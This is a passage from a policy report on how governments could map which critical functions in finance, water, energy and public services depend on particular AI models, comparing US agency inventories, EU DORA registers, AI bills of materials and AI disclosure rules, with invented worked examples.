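Much of this criticism is based on a standard that nobody set for the inventories. GAO lists their purposes as transparency, coordination between agencies, and responsible and lawful use. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* notes that they were never meant to include every use. Advocates of openness value the inventories highly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) called the 2024 edition a major leap in transparency, and New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) defended DHS's list as protecting people's rights and safety.

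The inventories partly meet that standard. Brookings could see the two conflicting labels on the prisoner tool only because the Justice Department had published both, and outsiders learned from DHS's revision that the translation tool had been in use for a year. The inventories also sometimes reveal AI inside equipment. For example, the Federal Bureau of Prisons reported an automated cabinet that dispenses medication, which a search of contracts for "AI" might well have missed.

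The high-impact label is a poor guide to which systems are critical, because it mostly identifies AI that could harm people while it is working, whereas dependence concerns the harm after it stops. The prisoner tool could wrongly influence someone's release, but if it were offline for a week, the main result would probably be a delay in assessments. GSA uses machine learning to look for intruders in its system logs, much like the utility's alarm, and if that stopped, an attack could go unnoticed. Yet none of the 445 high-impact entries, all of which are covered by AI Analytics' two registers, are from GSA.

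Login.gov's identity checks are not on the high-impact list, although the Social Security Administration put similar checks by a company called ID.me on it. The definition of high-impact includes some uses in critical infrastructure, so high-impact uses and critical functions overlap. But a planner who looked only at the 445 high-impact uses would miss systems that matter and spend time on many that don't.

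British and Dutch registers of public-sector algorithms serve much the same purpose as the American inventory. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government made mandatory for central departments in 2024, covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions with a public effect, so a model that schedules pumps could easily fall outside it. The Dutch register, which opened in December 2022, also accepts entries from municipalities and from the regional water boards that manage flood defences, so it can cover bodies that run infrastructure. Registration was voluntary at first, and a water board with no entry may still use algorithms. The EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems will also take entries from suppliers.

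OMB could adapt its existing inventory for emergencies. Agencies already have to identify someone who knows each system well enough to describe its purpose and outputs. They could ask the same person what staff would do without the AI, when they last practised doing it, and how long the public could wait. Asking only about systems that are deployed or in pilot would limit the work to fewer than 2,000 entries. The answers would still be self-reported, and DHS's revisions suggest that someone would need to check them.

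### Infrastructure outside the inventories

Few large infrastructure operators have to report to the inventory, and better questions would not change that. One that does is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. TVA's *Consolidated Artificial Intelligence Inventory* has 21 categories of common commercial use, and TVA states that it has not identified any high-impact AI. That may be correct, but TVA could still be unable to match supply to demand on a hot afternoon without its forecasting software. A forecast can be important to the grid without being the principal basis of a decision about anyone's rights or safety.

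Most other operators are private companies, states or local governments, and the federal inventory does not apply to them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates drinking water, but EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) covers only the agency's own projects, of which AI Analytics counts 29. EPA would have no reason to list a water utility like the invented one, even if all its pumps depended on AI. The Defense Department's exemption leaves another large gap.

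An emergency planner could learn a fair amount from these inventories about which federal offices have chatbots, but much less about AI use in power, water or payments. Payments are better documented than power or water because financial regulators separately require banks to record which suppliers support which functions.

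## Financial registers that tie suppliers to functions

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms in the European Union to keep a register of the companies that supply their digital services and of the functions each service supports. It has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies, trading venues and most other financial firms. DORA covers digital services in general rather than AI specifically. Its register is still closer to a set of dependency records than the US inventory is, because firms must also state what would happen if a service stopped.

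### How the tables link together

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the register's 15 tables column by column. Four keys connect the tables: a reference number for each contract, a code for each company, an identifier for each function, and a type of service. A bank might give card payments the identifier F7. One table links F7 to a contract and to the type of service bought under it. Another lists the companies that deliver the service. The direct supplier has rank 1, its sub-supplier has rank 2, and so on. For each sub-supplier, the bank also enters the code of the company it supplies, so a supervisor can see who supplies whom.

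Supervisors can follow these links in either direction. If a government planned to order an AI developer to shut down its models, a supervisor could search every bank's supply-chain table for the developer's code and look up the functions that the matching contracts support. Because the tables identify companies by standard codes, it doesn't matter how each bank spells their names. A similar search of the US inventory would be harder because its vendor field contains entries like "Python", which is a programming language.

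Several columns concern the effects of a stoppage. For each function, the bank states whether it is critical or important, its target time in hours for restoring it, and whether the impact of discontinuing it would be low, medium or high. If a service supports a critical function, the bank also rates its reliance on that service. The European Commission's *Annex I Instructions for completing the register of information* (2024) defines "full reliance" as meaning that a disruption would interrupt or damage the function immediately and severely, for a long period. "Material reliance" means that a disruption lasting more than a few minutes or hours would do significant but manageable damage. The bank then rates how hard it would be to replace the supplier or take the service back in-house, and states whether it has an exit plan and has identified an alternative supplier.

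### The entry for a bank's fraud screening

Suppose a bank buys fraud screening from a specialist vendor. The vendor's software sends the details of each card payment to a model hosted by an AI developer and returns a score. The bank rejects any payment with a bad score or no score. It still has older rules that could screen payments without AI, but nobody has run them for three years. The table compares the bank's entry with the six fields of a dependency record.

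| Field | What the bank enters | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI | Type of service: software-as-a-service | That it is AI, and which model |
| Where it runs | Country of provision: Ireland | The data centre, and where the model runs |
| Who supplies it | Rank 1: fraud vendor; rank 2: AI developer | Nothing, if the vendor has named the developer |
| Which function it serves | F7, card payments; critical | Nothing |
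| What happens without it | Full reliance; high impact; supplier hard to replace; exit plan exists | The old rules, and that they are untested |
| How soon | Immediately, from the reliance rating; target for restoring card payments: 2 hours | How long the public could tolerate the loss |

The first row is weak because none of the register's 19 types of service is AI. The law firm CMS's *EU’s final ITS version extends the scope of ICT services* points out that the definition of a digital service is to be read broadly. A hosted model therefore almost certainly counts as one, but the bank has to enter it under a general heading such as "software-as-a-service". All companies in one supply chain share the same type of service, so the developer's row has that heading too. A supervisor who already has a list of AI developers can search for them by code, but could not discover an unfamiliar one from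 the register.

The answers about stoppages also need careful reading. The two hours are the bank's own target, which it would miss if the developer's models stayed off for a month and the old rules failed. The bank enters only "yes" or "no" for whether it has an exit plan, and such a plan usually describes an orderly move to another supplier, which may take months. The alternative vendor it has in mind might rent the same model, and a supervisor may be unable to check because naming the alternative is optional. Each bank also defines low, medium and high impact for itself, which makes comparisons between banks unreliable.

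### Where the developer can drop out

The developer's place at rank 2 depends on two judgements by the bank. Banks generally have to list outside vendors' sub-suppliers only for services that support critical or important functions, and only if disruption at the sub-supplier would impair the service's security or continuity. If the bank treated fraud screening as a separate function and decided that it wasn't critical, the vendor would stay in the register but the developer could be left out. The developer could also be left out if the vendor assured the bank that it could switch to another model within minutes, even if the vendor had never tried.

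The bank also has to know that the developer exists. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used. In July 2026 the EU's financial supervisors issued a statement on how they expect firms to manage the risks of the most advanced models under DORA. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* says suppliers should expect closer scrutiny of their subcontracting as a result, but the statement puts no new legal duties on suppliers, including model developers.

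If the vendor accesses the model through a cloud company, the cloud company is listed at rank 2. The developer might then appear at rank 3, or not at all if the cloud company runs its own copy, as Microsoft does with some OpenAI models. Omitting the developer would be misleading if an order withdrew the model everywhere, but harmless if the order closed only the developer's own data centres. A bank that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers may have no contract to register.

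Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. The regulation lets firms add extra information to their registers in any format, so the bank could already record the model's name and the last test of its old rules, though it is not required to.

### The first collections

In 2024 the EU's three financial supervisory agencies, for banking, insurance and markets, ran a trial collection of these registers. Firms reported more than 25,000 contracts and roughly 10,000 suppliers, according to the consultancy EY, though most submissions were not complete registers. Only 6.5% of submissions passed all 116 data quality checks, and half of the rest failed five or fewer.

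The agencies responded by tightening the rules on identifiers. Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach* reports that the agencies would reject future registers that lacked identifiers for the financial firms themselves. If a supplier's identifier was missing, the firm would have to resubmit. Missing identifiers make shared suppliers harder to trace, because a search by code misses any company without one. But automatic checks cannot detect a sub-supplier that a bank never entered, so a register could pass them all and still omit the AI developer.

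National regulators had until the end of April 2025 to send in the first compulsory registers. These were good enough for the agencies to use as a starting point for choosing critical suppliers each year. Planning a shutdown requires more accurate data. A large cloud company appears in so many registers that a few hundred errors would hardly affect its ranking, but if a single row is missing, planners might not see which model a payment system depends on. The supervisors' copies also become outdated between collections, even if banks keep their own registers up to date.

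### Which suppliers the EU designated

On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical to the financial sector, which places them under direct EU oversight. The authorities first collected the data in firms' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists what they then considered: each supplier's importance to the financial system, how easily firms could replace it, how concentrated the market was and the range of services it provided. The 19 include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the list also covers data centre companies and makers of specialised financial technology.

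No company whose main business is AI is on the list. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* confirmed in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were still not on it. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable. The distinction between AI companies and the listed suppliers is slightly artificial, because Google develops leading models and both Google Cloud and Microsoft sell access to hosted models.

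European finance may still depend on specialist AI developers, even though none were among the first designations. Those designations used registers from early 2025, when banks used hosted models less. The registers may also undercount developers for the reasons that apply to the invented bank, especially if customers reach the developers' models through a designated cloud company. Supervisors would then see heavy reliance on the cloud company and little on the developer.

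### The British and international approaches

Britain divides the work between financial firms and their suppliers. Under its operational resilience rules, banks and insurers identify their important business services, map the people, technology and suppliers behind them, and set an "impact tolerance" for each service, the most disruption it could suffer before the harm became intolerable. The tolerance includes a maximum duration, which the DORA register lacks and which is close to the threshold needed to calculate hours to harm.

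A separate regime for critical third parties, in force since January 2025, allows the Treasury to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system. A designated supplier must map the resources and sub-suppliers behind its most important services to finance, and test whether it could keep those services running. The mapping could reveal links that no bank knows about, but only after the Treasury designates the supplier. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

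For now, British supervisors have to rely more on surveys. The 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority measures concentration among model suppliers better than the DORA register can, because its questions are specifically about AI. But an emergency planner cannot use its percentages to work out which bank's payments would stop if a supplier failed. Supervisors need records that link named suppliers to named functions, as the DORA register does.

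Other countries face the same difficulty. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption. They were held back by differing definitions of AI and by the difficulty of judging how critical a given AI service was. The board proposed indicators of supplier concentration and of how easily firms could replace a supplier. DORA's columns on criticality and substitutability already record some of this information, though not for AI specifically.

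### Could water, health or energy use the same design?

The main objection is the amount of work registers require. Few banks passed every check in the trial, even though they have compliance departments and have reported to supervisors for decades. The United States has about 150,000 water systems, many of them tiny. If each took one working day to complete a register, the total would be about 600 working years, and much of that time would go to confirming that small systems use no AI. A hospital, by contrast, would have hundreds of devices and software products to trace.

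Most of that burden is avoidable. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024) limits it by requiring details of risk and sub-suppliers only for services that support critical or important functions. A register for emergencies could be narrower still and cover only AI in critical functions at large operators. The hypothetical water utility would then need two entries, one for the demand forecast and one for the alarm. If a thousand utilities buy the same alarm, the monitoring firm could describe its supply chain once for all of them, and each utility would add only its own fallback and the number of hours before a failure causes harm. Energy is probably the easiest place to start, because a few large companies run much of the grid and already report to regulators.

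Regulators' limited legal authority may be a bigger obstacle than paperwork. Financial supervisors can fine banks or restrict their business, while water regulators often have less power over digital matters. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and two water associations challenged it in court. A compulsory AI register would probably need new legislation, at least in the United States.

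The design would also need to change to suit physical equipment. DORA's register is built around contracts for services, and its hardware category covers devices provided "in a form of a service". A water utility may buy a pump controller outright and keep it for 20 years without any contract that mentions the AI model inside. Its register would have to list equipment as well as services, and the utility could complete the entry only if the manufacturer disclosed what the controller contained.

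## Bills of materials for AI

A manufacturer could disclose what is in its pump controller's software by publishing a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. Most programs consist largely of parts that other people wrote, and those parts contain further parts. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 July with partners in 13 other countries, sets out what the list should include. Each component should have a name, a version, a producer, a licence, at least one standard identifier and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the component's file that changes if anyone alters the file. The list should also show which components need which others.

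Companies use these lists mainly for security. When researchers find a flaw in a component, as in the Log4Shell emergency of 2021, a company can search its lists for that component instead of inspecting every program. Someone planning a shutdown would want to search for an AI model the same way, but ordinary lists often omit models.

### Why ordinary lists miss models

Developers either build a model into their program or have the program call it over a network, as *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) notes. A built-in model is mostly a large file of numbers, and CISA lets vendors leave files that are not code out of a bill of materials. The tools that generate these lists may also miss the file because, according to *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), they rely on package managers, programs that install and record components.

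A file that an engineer copies in by hand has no such record. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 ready-to-run software bundles from the public site Docker Hub. About half contained components installed by hand, and well-known tools missed 30% to 70% of those components. A hand-copied AI model would probably be just as easy to miss, though the study was not about AI.

A hosted model is not part of the program that calls it. The program's bill of materials may list an AI company's library for calling its models, which is a useful clue. But the library's name doesn't show which model the program calls, and a programmer can call a model without the library by sending an ordinary web request.

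CISA's rules are ambiguous about whether a hosted model counts as a dependency. They include cloud services and AI systems as possible components, and define a dependency as a relationship in which "one component is necessary for the operation of the other". A hosted model can easily meet that definition, but it does not fit the explanation that follows, which describes one component as including another. CISA leaves any extra fields for cloud services and AI to other guidance, so two careful vendors could treat the same hosted model differently.

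### What the G7 elements add

An AI bill of materials also lists the models, datasets and services that make up an AI system. The main international guidance is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026. The group consists of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, working with the European Commission. The guidance proposes 50 elements in seven clusters, to be used in addition to the general ones.

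| Cluster | What it records | Use for finding dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the record, when and with what tool; which components include or derive from others | Shows how old the record is and how components connect |
| System level properties | The product's name, version, producer and components; how data flows between them; intended application | High, because data flows can reveal hosted models |
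| Models | Each model's name, identifier, version, producer, hash, licence, training and origins | High, because it identifies the model and its developer |
| Datasets | The data's source, content, sensitivity and licence | Low, because a finished model keeps working without its training data |
| Infrastructure | Software needed to run the system; a link to a list of its hardware | Moderate, but no element for location |
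| Security properties | Protective measures, certificates, known vulnerabilities | Low |
| Key performance indicators | Security test results, uptime, delays | Low, because past uptime doesn't show what would happen without the AI |

Hosted models are most likely to appear under "system data flow", in the second cluster. The group's examples for this element include the interfaces of external services that the system uses, but these are only examples, so a vendor could fill in the element by describing how data moves inside its own product. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, a notice from an organisation that shares security information among water utilities, recommends AI bills of materials partly because they can show which external services a utility relies on. That benefit depends on how fully vendors complete the "system data flow" element.

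The G7's models cluster allows several producers for one model, including companies that only adapted it, while CISA's general rule allows one producer per component. The G7 approach is better for planning a shutdown. If a monitoring firm adapts another company's model and lists only itself, a search for the original developer will miss the product. Even if the developer is listed, an order against it might not stop a copy on the monitoring firm's own computers.

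The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered an element for a system's level of autonomy. It recognised that autonomy was relevant to security, especially for AI agents, but left the element out of the minimum set. Planners worried about loss of control would therefore need another way to identify the most autonomous systems.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

Vendors need to use a common file format so that people can search thousands of records at once. CISA names two widely used formats: SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, and CycloneDX, which comes from the software security organisation OWASP.

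SPDX gained fields for models and datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group of more than 90 people considered 103 possible fields and settled on 36. These include a model's type, training, limitations and energy use, alongside the general fields for its name, version and supplier. Interviews with ten practitioners from outside the working group tested the choice. The new version had a place for everything they wanted to record except configuration and deployment details, which the group had postponed because they were difficult to capture. A vendor would most likely use deployment fields to state where a model runs.

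CycloneDX lists a model as a component, like a library, and can include details of the model's training and limits. It also has a separate list of services, where a vendor can enter a hosted model's provider and network address. This makes it easier to distinguish a hosted model from one included in the product.

Anyone searching a mixed collection has to handle both formats. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* found that three tools that can write both formats could produce inconsistent records of the same project when a user switched formats.

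### An example record and search

PipeWatch is a hypothetical rival to the water utility's alarm, made by a hypothetical company called Harrow. A small model on the utility's own server flags unusual pressure readings. PipeWatch sends the flagged readings to Orion 3, a general model hosted by an AI company called Northlake, which ranks them by urgency. Harrow's record might contain the following.

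| Entry | PipeWatch | Pressure model | Orion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Application | Local model | Hosted model |
| Identifier | harrow/pipewatch | harrow/pressure | northlake/orion-3 |
| Producer | Harrow | Harrow | Northlake |
| Version | 4.2 | 1.3 | 3; exact build unknown |
| Hash | a91f… | 5c07… | Unknown |
| How PipeWatch reaches it | – | File on the same server | Network call to Northlake |
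| Needed by | – | PipeWatch | PipeWatch |

Suppose a government is considering an order to stop Orion 3, and a planner has records for 10,000 products. The planner lists every identifier for Orion 3, including any that cloud companies use when they resell it, then searches the records for them and finds 40 products, including PipeWatch. The planner adds the 40 to the list and searches for records that name any of them as a component. This finds six more, including TownControl, a control-room program with PipeWatch built in. Another round finds nothing new, so the search ends with 46 products. The search will end even if some products depend on each other in a circle, because each product joins the list only once.

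If the order covered all of Northlake's models, the planner would start from the producer's name instead. Either way, the pressure model would keep running, and PipeWatch might still be able to flag unusual readings without ranking them. The record lists both models as required, but it doesn't show how much of its work PipeWatch could do with only one.

Omissions add up along the chain. Suppose each link has an 80% chance of appearing in the records, independently of the others. The search then has an 80% chance of finding PipeWatch, which is one link away, a 64% chance of finding TownControl, which is two links away, and a 51% chance of finding a product three links away. The search is most likely to miss the products furthest from the AI company, and the users of those products are also the least likely to know about the model.

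### How complete the records are

Research on ordinary software shows that the choice of tool greatly affects how many components a bill of materials lists. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three common tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and compared their output with lockfiles, which record the exact version of every component that a project installs. On JavaScript, cdxgen listed an average of 98.72% of the components, Syft 43.78% and Trivy 32.71%. On Rust, all three listed more than 80%.

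Syft and Trivy scored low on JavaScript mainly because they tend to leave out components that programmers use only to build and test the software. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 components that the finished program used and none of the 4,930 that only its developers needed. The omitted components matter little at first in an emergency, so the low scores make the tools look less useful for this purpose than they are.

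Two other results from Prado and colleagues would hinder a search more. When they removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty records, which a planner could mistake for products with no outside components. None of the three tools filled in the supplier field for any component in either language, so searching that field for a company name would find nothing. Syft and Trivy can also miss components in Python, the usual language for AI software. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that when the two tools read a common type of Python component list, they reported only the components that developers had named directly with an exact version.

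Merging several tools' records makes a bill of materials somewhat more complete. *sbom-unifier* (2026), a program that does this, filled 50% of required and optional fields for every test project, compared with 42% for the best single tool. But merging cannot add a hosted model that none of the tools detected.

The largest study of bills of materials for AI models covers Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate a bill of materials for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool also scored each bill for completeness. The average score was 54.31 out of 100, and none was above 68.70.

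These records would be more useful to a planner than the score suggests, because the gaps are mostly in fields that matter less for mapping dependence. Every record gave the model's name, version and a standard identifier, and almost all named a supplier. Only 39.35% listed datasets and 16.74% described technical limitations, but neither affects whether a product stops working when its model does. The named supplier may not be the original developer, since many models on the site are modified copies that someone else may have uploaded.

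The records contained much less information about what a model is for. Only 211, or 0.22%, had a meaningful description, and none had anything in the fields for intended use or application. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits may affect which fields appear, so the site may have some of the missing information. Their sample also consists of downloadable models, not products that use them, so it is weak evidence of how well vendors would record a hosted model like Orion 3.

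A vendor can probably produce a better record than an outsider. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that collects information from the software that developers use to track their training runs, and has a language model write the descriptive fields from code and documentation. Pepe and colleagues tested it on eight open-source projects and rated 59% of 124 fields as perfect and another 32% as good. The facts taken directly from the tracking software were consistently perfect, while the language model sometimes invented details. The sample is small, and a customer would rarely have access to a vendor's tracking software or code. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that at a large multinational that tried the SPDX fields, automatic collection from outside sources could fill only 40% of the fields for other companies' models.

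### Changing models and reluctant suppliers

Northlake could replace the model behind the name "Orion 3" without Harrow noticing. Harrow never has the model's file, so it can't calculate a hash to detect the change. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells vendors in this position to enter "unknown". This is a serious weakness for security but matters less for a shutdown, because an order to close Northlake's service would apply to whichever version was running.

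It matters more if Harrow switches from Northlake to another developer. CISA recommends a new record with every release, but accepts that cloud products change so often that this could overwhelm vendors and customers. It suggests that customers' systems could collect up-to-date records automatically. That would help with a product that uses one model at a time. If a product chooses between several models for each request, its record would have to list them all, and a planner still couldn't tell whether the product would work without one of them.

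A chain of records also ends at the first supplier that refuses to provide one. CISA asks vendors to include the components of their components, but sets no minimum depth. The vendor of the utility's alarm could name its sub-supplier but leave out any AI company whose model the sub-supplier rents. CISA also asks vendors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. An answer of "withheld" is useful in an emergency because a regulator with the power to demand the information could get it from the vendor. If the answer is "unknown", the regulator would have to ask the next company in the supply chain.

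Many vendors will probably not produce AI records for now. The G7 elements are voluntary, as Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out, and *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes the low use of both ordinary and AI bills of materials to limited awareness and a lack of mature, easy-to-use tools. An EU law will make ordinary bills of materials compulsory for many products from December 2027. Elsewhere, customers may have to ask. A utility with 340 employees has little influence over a large software company, but a vendor can give the same record to all its customers, so pressure from a few large customers may be enough.

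Even a complete record describes a product, not the function it serves. The search for Orion 3 found 46 products but no waterworks or hospitals, because a bill of materials doesn't list who bought the product. PipeWatch's record would be the same whether a utility had kept its night patrol or abolished it. The G7 element for "intended application area" might contain "water" or "cybersecurity", which narrows the search to a sector at best.

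The utility could supply the rest by entering PipeWatch's identifier in a register like the one European banks keep. A planner could then trace Orion 3 through PipeWatch to a particular town's water supply. Harrow would have to provide its record first, and neither the G7 elements nor the CISA elements require it to do so.

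## Legal and contractual duties to disclose AI in products

Harrow might still have to provide its record if a law or contract required it. Several laws and purchasing rules now require suppliers to disclose something about the AI in their products, or let customers ask about it. In the table, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a high-risk system is one that the EU's AI Act allows only under strict conditions.

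| Rule | Who tells whom | What | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system tells its users | Purpose, limits and upkeep | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside products |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Supplier of a component tells the provider | What the provider needs to comply | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 49 | Provider tells a public register | The system and its purpose | 2 December 2027 |
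| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developer of a general model tells companies that build on it | Capabilities and limits | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer tells regulators, on request | Software bill of materials | 11 December 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Vendor tells a federal agency, if the contract requires it | Use of AI | Autumn 2025 |
| US memorandum M-26-05 | Software maker tells a federal agency, if asked | Security practices or bill of materials | January 2026 |
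| GSA's AI clause | Contractor tells the purchasing official | Changes of model, incidents | 19 October 2026 |
| UK procurement guidance | Bidder tells a government department, if asked | AI in the service offered | March 2024 |

### The EU's AI Act

The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The European Commission had wanted to tie the start to readiness, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

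Suppose Harrow sells PipeWatch to a European waterworks. Article 53 already requires Northlake, which hosts the general model Orion 3, to give Harrow documentation about that model. If PipeWatch counts as high-risk, Article 25 will also require a written agreement between the two companies covering the information and technical access Harrow needs. Harrow will then have to give the waterworks instructions covering PipeWatch's purpose, accuracy, known risks and maintenance, but Article 13 does not require those instructions to name Northlake. Harrow must describe any pre-trained models from other companies in its technical file, which regulators can demand but its customers cannot. The waterworks could therefore receive everything the Act entitles it to and still not know that an order against Northlake would affect it.

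Whether PipeWatch is high-risk depends on what counts as a "safety component". The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55, an explanatory passage, describes them as systems that protect infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". It gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. PipeWatch, the invented utility's alarm, looks for both leaks and intruders, and probably qualifies because of the leak detection. A vendor that sold the intruder detection separately could avoid the label for that product.

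The utility's demand forecast would probably fall outside the definition, because it schedules pumps and protects nothing directly. Yet losing it in a heatwave could empty the reservoirs if the fallback also failed. The definition was written for AI that endangers people when it malfunctions, and it poorly fits a model that a waterworks needs in order to operate. The Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) dates to about the same time as the Omnibus, could still change how regulators read the definition.

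Registration will be of limited help in mapping which critical infrastructure depends on AI. Article 49 requires providers to enter most listed high-risk systems in an EU database, but those for critical infrastructure go in national registers instead. Public authorities generally have to register their own use of a high-risk system, which would link the product to a particular user, but the Act exempts critical infrastructure systems from this requirement. A national register might therefore list PipeWatch without listing any of the waterworks that use it.

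Providers may also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The Commission proposed ending the duty to register such systems. Parliament and the Council restored the duty but simplified the information required, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The register entries help with mapping because they show which listed systems providers consider not high-risk, and outsiders can challenge doubtful classifications.

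The postponement also affects old equipment, because the high-risk rules mostly exempt systems sold before the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A pump controller installed in 2027 could run for 20 years without its maker having to supply the new instructions. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, one transparency duty was not delayed: providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must still make clear that those people are dealing with AI. That rule would cover a chatbot that answers a utility's customers, but not the models that help run its pumps.

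### The Cyber Resilience Act

Pump controllers fall more clearly under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must draw up a software bill of materials in a common machine-readable format, covering at least the components that the product uses directly (its top-level dependencies). Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, so they already have a reason to find out what their products contain.

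A regulator can demand the bill of materials, but the manufacturer decides whether customers see it. The minimum required detail is also low. If PipeWatch is one component of TownControl, the control-room program from the earlier example, TownControl's bill of materials could name PipeWatch without listing PipeWatch's own components.

The Act is harder to apply to hosted models. It treats remote computing as part of a product if two conditions are met. The product must lose one of its functions without the remote computing, which is close to the removal test, and the manufacturer must have designed the remote software or had it developed under its own responsibility. Orion 3 meets the first condition, because PipeWatch cannot rank its alerts without it, but it probably fails the second, because Northlake developed it for anyone who wants to rent it.

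### Purchasing rules in the United States and Britain

The United States has no general law like these two, but federal agencies can ask for the same information when they buy. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the White House memorandum known as M-25-22, sets the current policy. Under it, agencies should consider whether a contract should require vendors to disclose AI that nobody requested, and they should be notified before vendors add new AI features to products they have already bought. Agencies have to judge for themselves when unannounced AI is enough of a risk to ask about, which is difficult if they don't know where to expect it.

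Federal policy on software security also became more discretionary. From 2022, the White House required agencies to obtain a standard declaration from software makers that they followed secure development practices. Memorandum M-26-05 withdrew that requirement in January 2026. Agencies may still ask for the declaration or a bill of materials, and must keep inventories of their own software and hardware. The declaration form had no question about AI, so planners lost no data on AI dependence, but the government lost the opportunity to add such a question to a form that nearly every software supplier had to sign.

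British guidance includes two model questions that government departments can ask bidders, on whether they used AI to write the bid and whether AI is part of the product or service. Departments should treat the answers as information and not score them, so bidders have little to lose by answering honestly. But asking is optional, the guidance is addressed to central government, and suppliers answer before the contract starts. An engineering firm that switches to AI for the first review of pipe inspection videos halfway through a contract would have truthfully answered "no" when it bid.

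### A clause in three versions

GSA, which buys for much of the federal government, tried to make answering such questions a standard duty. Its AI clause went through three versions in 2026, and the changes show what suppliers would and would not accept. GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, the second on 17 June and the final text on 28 September. The second and third versions cover only large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

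| | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI systems, as defined in a 2022 law | LLMs | LLMs |
| Trigger | A contract for AI capabilities | An LLM will process government data | An LLM is a "material feature", and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Exceptions | Common commercial products with AI embedded in them | The same for LLMs; LLMs incidental to the purchase | The contractor's internal use; LLMs incidental or ancillary to the product |
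| Disclosure | All AI systems used, within 30 days of award | All LLMs "used or made available" and the companies behind them, normally within 120 days of starting work | 30 days' notice before adding or replacing an LLM |
| Remedy | Suspension; removal costs if the contractor breaks the rules on bias | The same, with a cap set in each contract | Suspension at any time; removal costs up to 25% of the order |

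The March definition comes from the Advancing American AI Act, the law behind the federal inventory. It covers any software that operates "in whole or in part" using machine learning or other AI, but excludes common products such as word processors. The duty to disclose was equally broad, covering everything used to perform the contract. Mondaq's *AI For GSA Contractors* (2026) warned that the duty might apply to companies that sold the government no AI.

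Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes the final clause's two-part trigger. If either exception applies, the clause is automatically removed from the contract. A purchasing official can override this, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Legal 500 also lists the clause's main deadlines but includes none for an initial list of models, so it is unclear whether that duty survived from June.

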